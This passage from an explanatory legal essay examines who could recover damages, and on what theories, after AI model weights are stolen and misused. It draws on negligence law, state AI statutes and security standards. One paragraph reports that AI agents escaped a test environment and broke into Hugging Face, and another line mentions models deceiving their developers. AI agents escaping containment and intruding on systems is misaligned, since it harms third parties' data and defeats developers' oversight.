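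| Loss | Amount | Could the claimant recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| User's identity protection | $120 | Probably, if buying it was reasonable |
| User's overpayment for weak security | $12, if security was worth 5 percent of the price | Yes, if the contract promised security |
| User's distress | No fixed value | Usually not |
| Hospital's damaged equipment | $2 million | Yes, if it proves negligence |
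| Hospital's rebuilt computer systems | $4 million | Uncertain |
| Hospital's cancelled operations | $14 million | Depends heavily on the state |
| Shareholder's fall in share value | $14,000 | Only the part that a misleading statement caused |

The theories of loss from the Anthem case apply only to the user. The hospital never bought anything from the developer, so it has no bargain to enforce, and it has no stolen personal information to value.

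The user might do better with the fixed damages in California's Consumer Privacy Act. The Act covers only certain kinds of information, including medical information, and a remark to a chatbot about depression may not count as medical. If 250,000 users in California had records that qualified, the original minimum of $100 each would come to $25 million. The developer might avoid a class action if its terms of use contained a waiver like Marriott's.

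The economic loss rule is the hospital's main obstacle. If the attack physically ruined $2 million of equipment, that is property damage, and the rule does not bar that part of the claim. It is less clear whether erased files count as property damage. Cancelled operations are a financial loss, and many states would refuse to compensate a hospital that had no relationship with the developer. Pennsylvania is more permissive than most, but the duty its Supreme Court recognised in *Dittman* arose because an employer had collected its workers' data, and the developer had collected nothing from the hospital.

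A claim for physical injury would avoid most of these difficulties. A patient who suffered brain damage because the attack disabled her bedside monitors would clearly have standing, and the economic loss rule would not apply. She could also claim for pain and distress, which OPM's victims could not. She would still have to prove causation, and the developer could blame the hospital for its own weak security. If a jury awarded her $5 million and put 20 percent of the fault on the developer, the developer would owe her $1 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. She would probably collect nothing from the gang or the foreign state.

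The shareholder's claim depends least on what the thieves do with the model. If the developer had told investors that it protected its weights against foreign states, the two written warnings would be strong evidence that managers knew this was untrue. The shareholder could sue months before anyone attacked the hospital. A developer that had said little about its security might defeat the claim, as Marriott did.

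### When the government is the customer

The ruling against KeyPoint carries over to developers that work for the government. Such work already involves transporting weights. Ramakrishnan quotes a report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. He imagines a similar delivery in which the developer takes too few precautions and a foreign adversary intercepts the model.

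The developer would have a defence if the government had dictated its precautions. After the Supreme Court's *GEO* and *Hencely* decisions in 2026, the developer would have to prove this, and a contract that only required secure delivery would not be enough. The defence could become more useful if security agencies start to specify in detail how developers must guard their weights. A company that followed those instructions and still had its weights stolen would have a much better argument than KeyPoint had.

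State secrets would be a problem here too, and a worse one for the hospital than for OPM's victims. In the United States, perhaps only intelligence agencies would know how the foreign state had used its copy, or whether the gang had it. If they refused to disclose this, the hospital might be unable to show which model the gang had used. The hospital would also probably lack the kind of published audits and congressional report that OPM's victims could use.

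The hospital might not learn of the theft. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer. A developer could therefore lose its weights to a spy and have nothing to report under these laws until somebody got hurt. The paper argues that developers should have to report any theft of a model. In this example, the company would probably have had to tell its users about the intrusion because their chat records were stolen, but not necessarily about the weights.

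### How much security is reasonable?

Negligence law doesn't require perfect security. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose better protection would cost a developer $100 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a theft from 4 percent to 1 percent. If a theft would cause $5 billion of harm on average, the protection would prevent $150 million of expected harm a year, and a reasonable company would buy it. If the average harm were $1 billion, it would prevent only $30 million, and going without it would not be negligent. This comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody has good figures for either the chance of a theft or the harm it would cause.

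A court might look to published standards instead. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought developers could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need the government's help to do so.

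Expert witnesses could use the levels as a common language, but the levels don't determine which one the law requires. A developer that had reached level 3 and was still breached by a determined foreign state could make the strongest version of an argument Anthem might have made, that no reasonable company could have kept this attacker out. The written warnings in this example make that argument harder. If the intruder used a weakness that level 2 should have removed, its ability to carry out much more advanced attacks would not matter.

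*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal force, because judges and juries can use them to decide what was reasonable. It emphasises the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Judges and juries could also use industry promises in a similar way, such as the one leading developers made to the White House in 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased weights.

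A company can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which barges sank with their cargo while being towed by tugboats that had no working radio receivers to pick up weather reports. The court found the tugboat owners negligent even though most tugboats did not carry such receivers, because a radio cost very little compared with the cargo. If every AI developer protected its weights badly, a court could similarly find all of them negligent.

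The same paper compares AI companies to nuclear operators, who it says remain liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate. It argues that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse. The comparison is useful but limited, because Congress wrote special rules for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires insurance and caps what the industry has to pay. AI developers have no such cap or guaranteed insurance.

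### What the new state laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law prescribes a particular level of security, so a developer that failed to meet ambitious commitments would face more legal risk than one that had promised little.

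Even so, the laws make it harder for a developer to say as little as possible, as Marriott did, because it has to publish something. The hospital's lawyers could compare the framework with what the company did. They might also argue that the statute itself sets the standard of care, as Equifax's victims did with the Federal Trade Commission Act. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature wrote that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The findings do not create a right to sue, but a judge might find them helpful in deciding whether developers owe a duty to strangers.

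The state's attorney general enforces each law. Neither the hospital nor the user could sue for the penalties, which in California are at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. But the attorney general could act right after the theft, without waiting for the gang to attack anyone.

California has shown how a state can sue over poor safeguards without a class of injured consumers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, which would be little basis for a class action. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He wants the court to order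 the company to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to make each of two defendants pay $2,500 per violation. The penalties would reach the $115 million that Anthem paid its members if each defendant had committed 23,000 violations.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The tugboat owners had a similar excuse. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights in this incident, so the case will not settle whether a developer can escape liability because the thief was foreign.

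### Should the law shield developers?

Some people think developers should not be liable when others misuse their models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, has argued that liability should attach to particular applications rather than the underlying technology. Ball, a policy researcher, proposes letting developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Developers that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

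The case for a shield rests partly on doubts about juries. Fathom, an advocacy group where Ball was a fellow when he made his proposal, expects negligence suits against AI companies to resemble those over data breaches, in which plaintiffs complain that a company ignored known weaknesses or failed to encrypt its files. It worries that people without technical expertise would set the standard of care, and only after the damage. A juror might have to decide whether a company had behaved reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that had since changed completely. By then, other developers would learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

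This objection is serious in lawsuits about how a model behaves, because nobody is sure what the best precautions are. It has less force in lawsuits over stolen weights. Companies have protected valuable files for decades, and a juror does not need to understand AI to see that managers ignored two written warnings.

Ball's shield might not apply to a theft, since a spy is not a customer. Treating theft differently from customer misuse also makes sense, because developers who had to pay whenever a customer misused a model might withhold abilities that are valuable to everyone else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that one of its students becomes a hacker. Making developers pay for careless storage would not discourage them from offering such a model. It would slow research and make it more expensive, because strict security gets in the way of staff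 who work with the weights, but a court can take that into account when it decides what security was reasonable.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but does not think it is enough, partly because a developer that investigates its own weaknesses creates documents that plaintiffs can later use against it. In the example, the developer would have been in a stronger legal position if its security staff had never written their warnings, although the weights would have been no safer. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to look for harm or to disclose it.

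He also suggests making developers pay more, and their directors personally liable, if a catastrophe happened because the developer lacked a specific precaution that a comparable developer already used. The most careful company would then set the minimum for the others, and jurors wouldn't have to work out a standard themselves. But companies might become reluctant to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution, or at least to disclose that they had.

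The other concern is that a developer cannot pay more than it has. If gangs used the stolen model against 1,000 hospitals and each lost $20 million, the hospitals would lose $20 billion in total. A company that might go bankrupt has little reason to care whether it owes $20 billion or $200 billion. Ramakrishnan fears that a company already facing ruinous claims might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are dealing with such risks before anyone is harmed.
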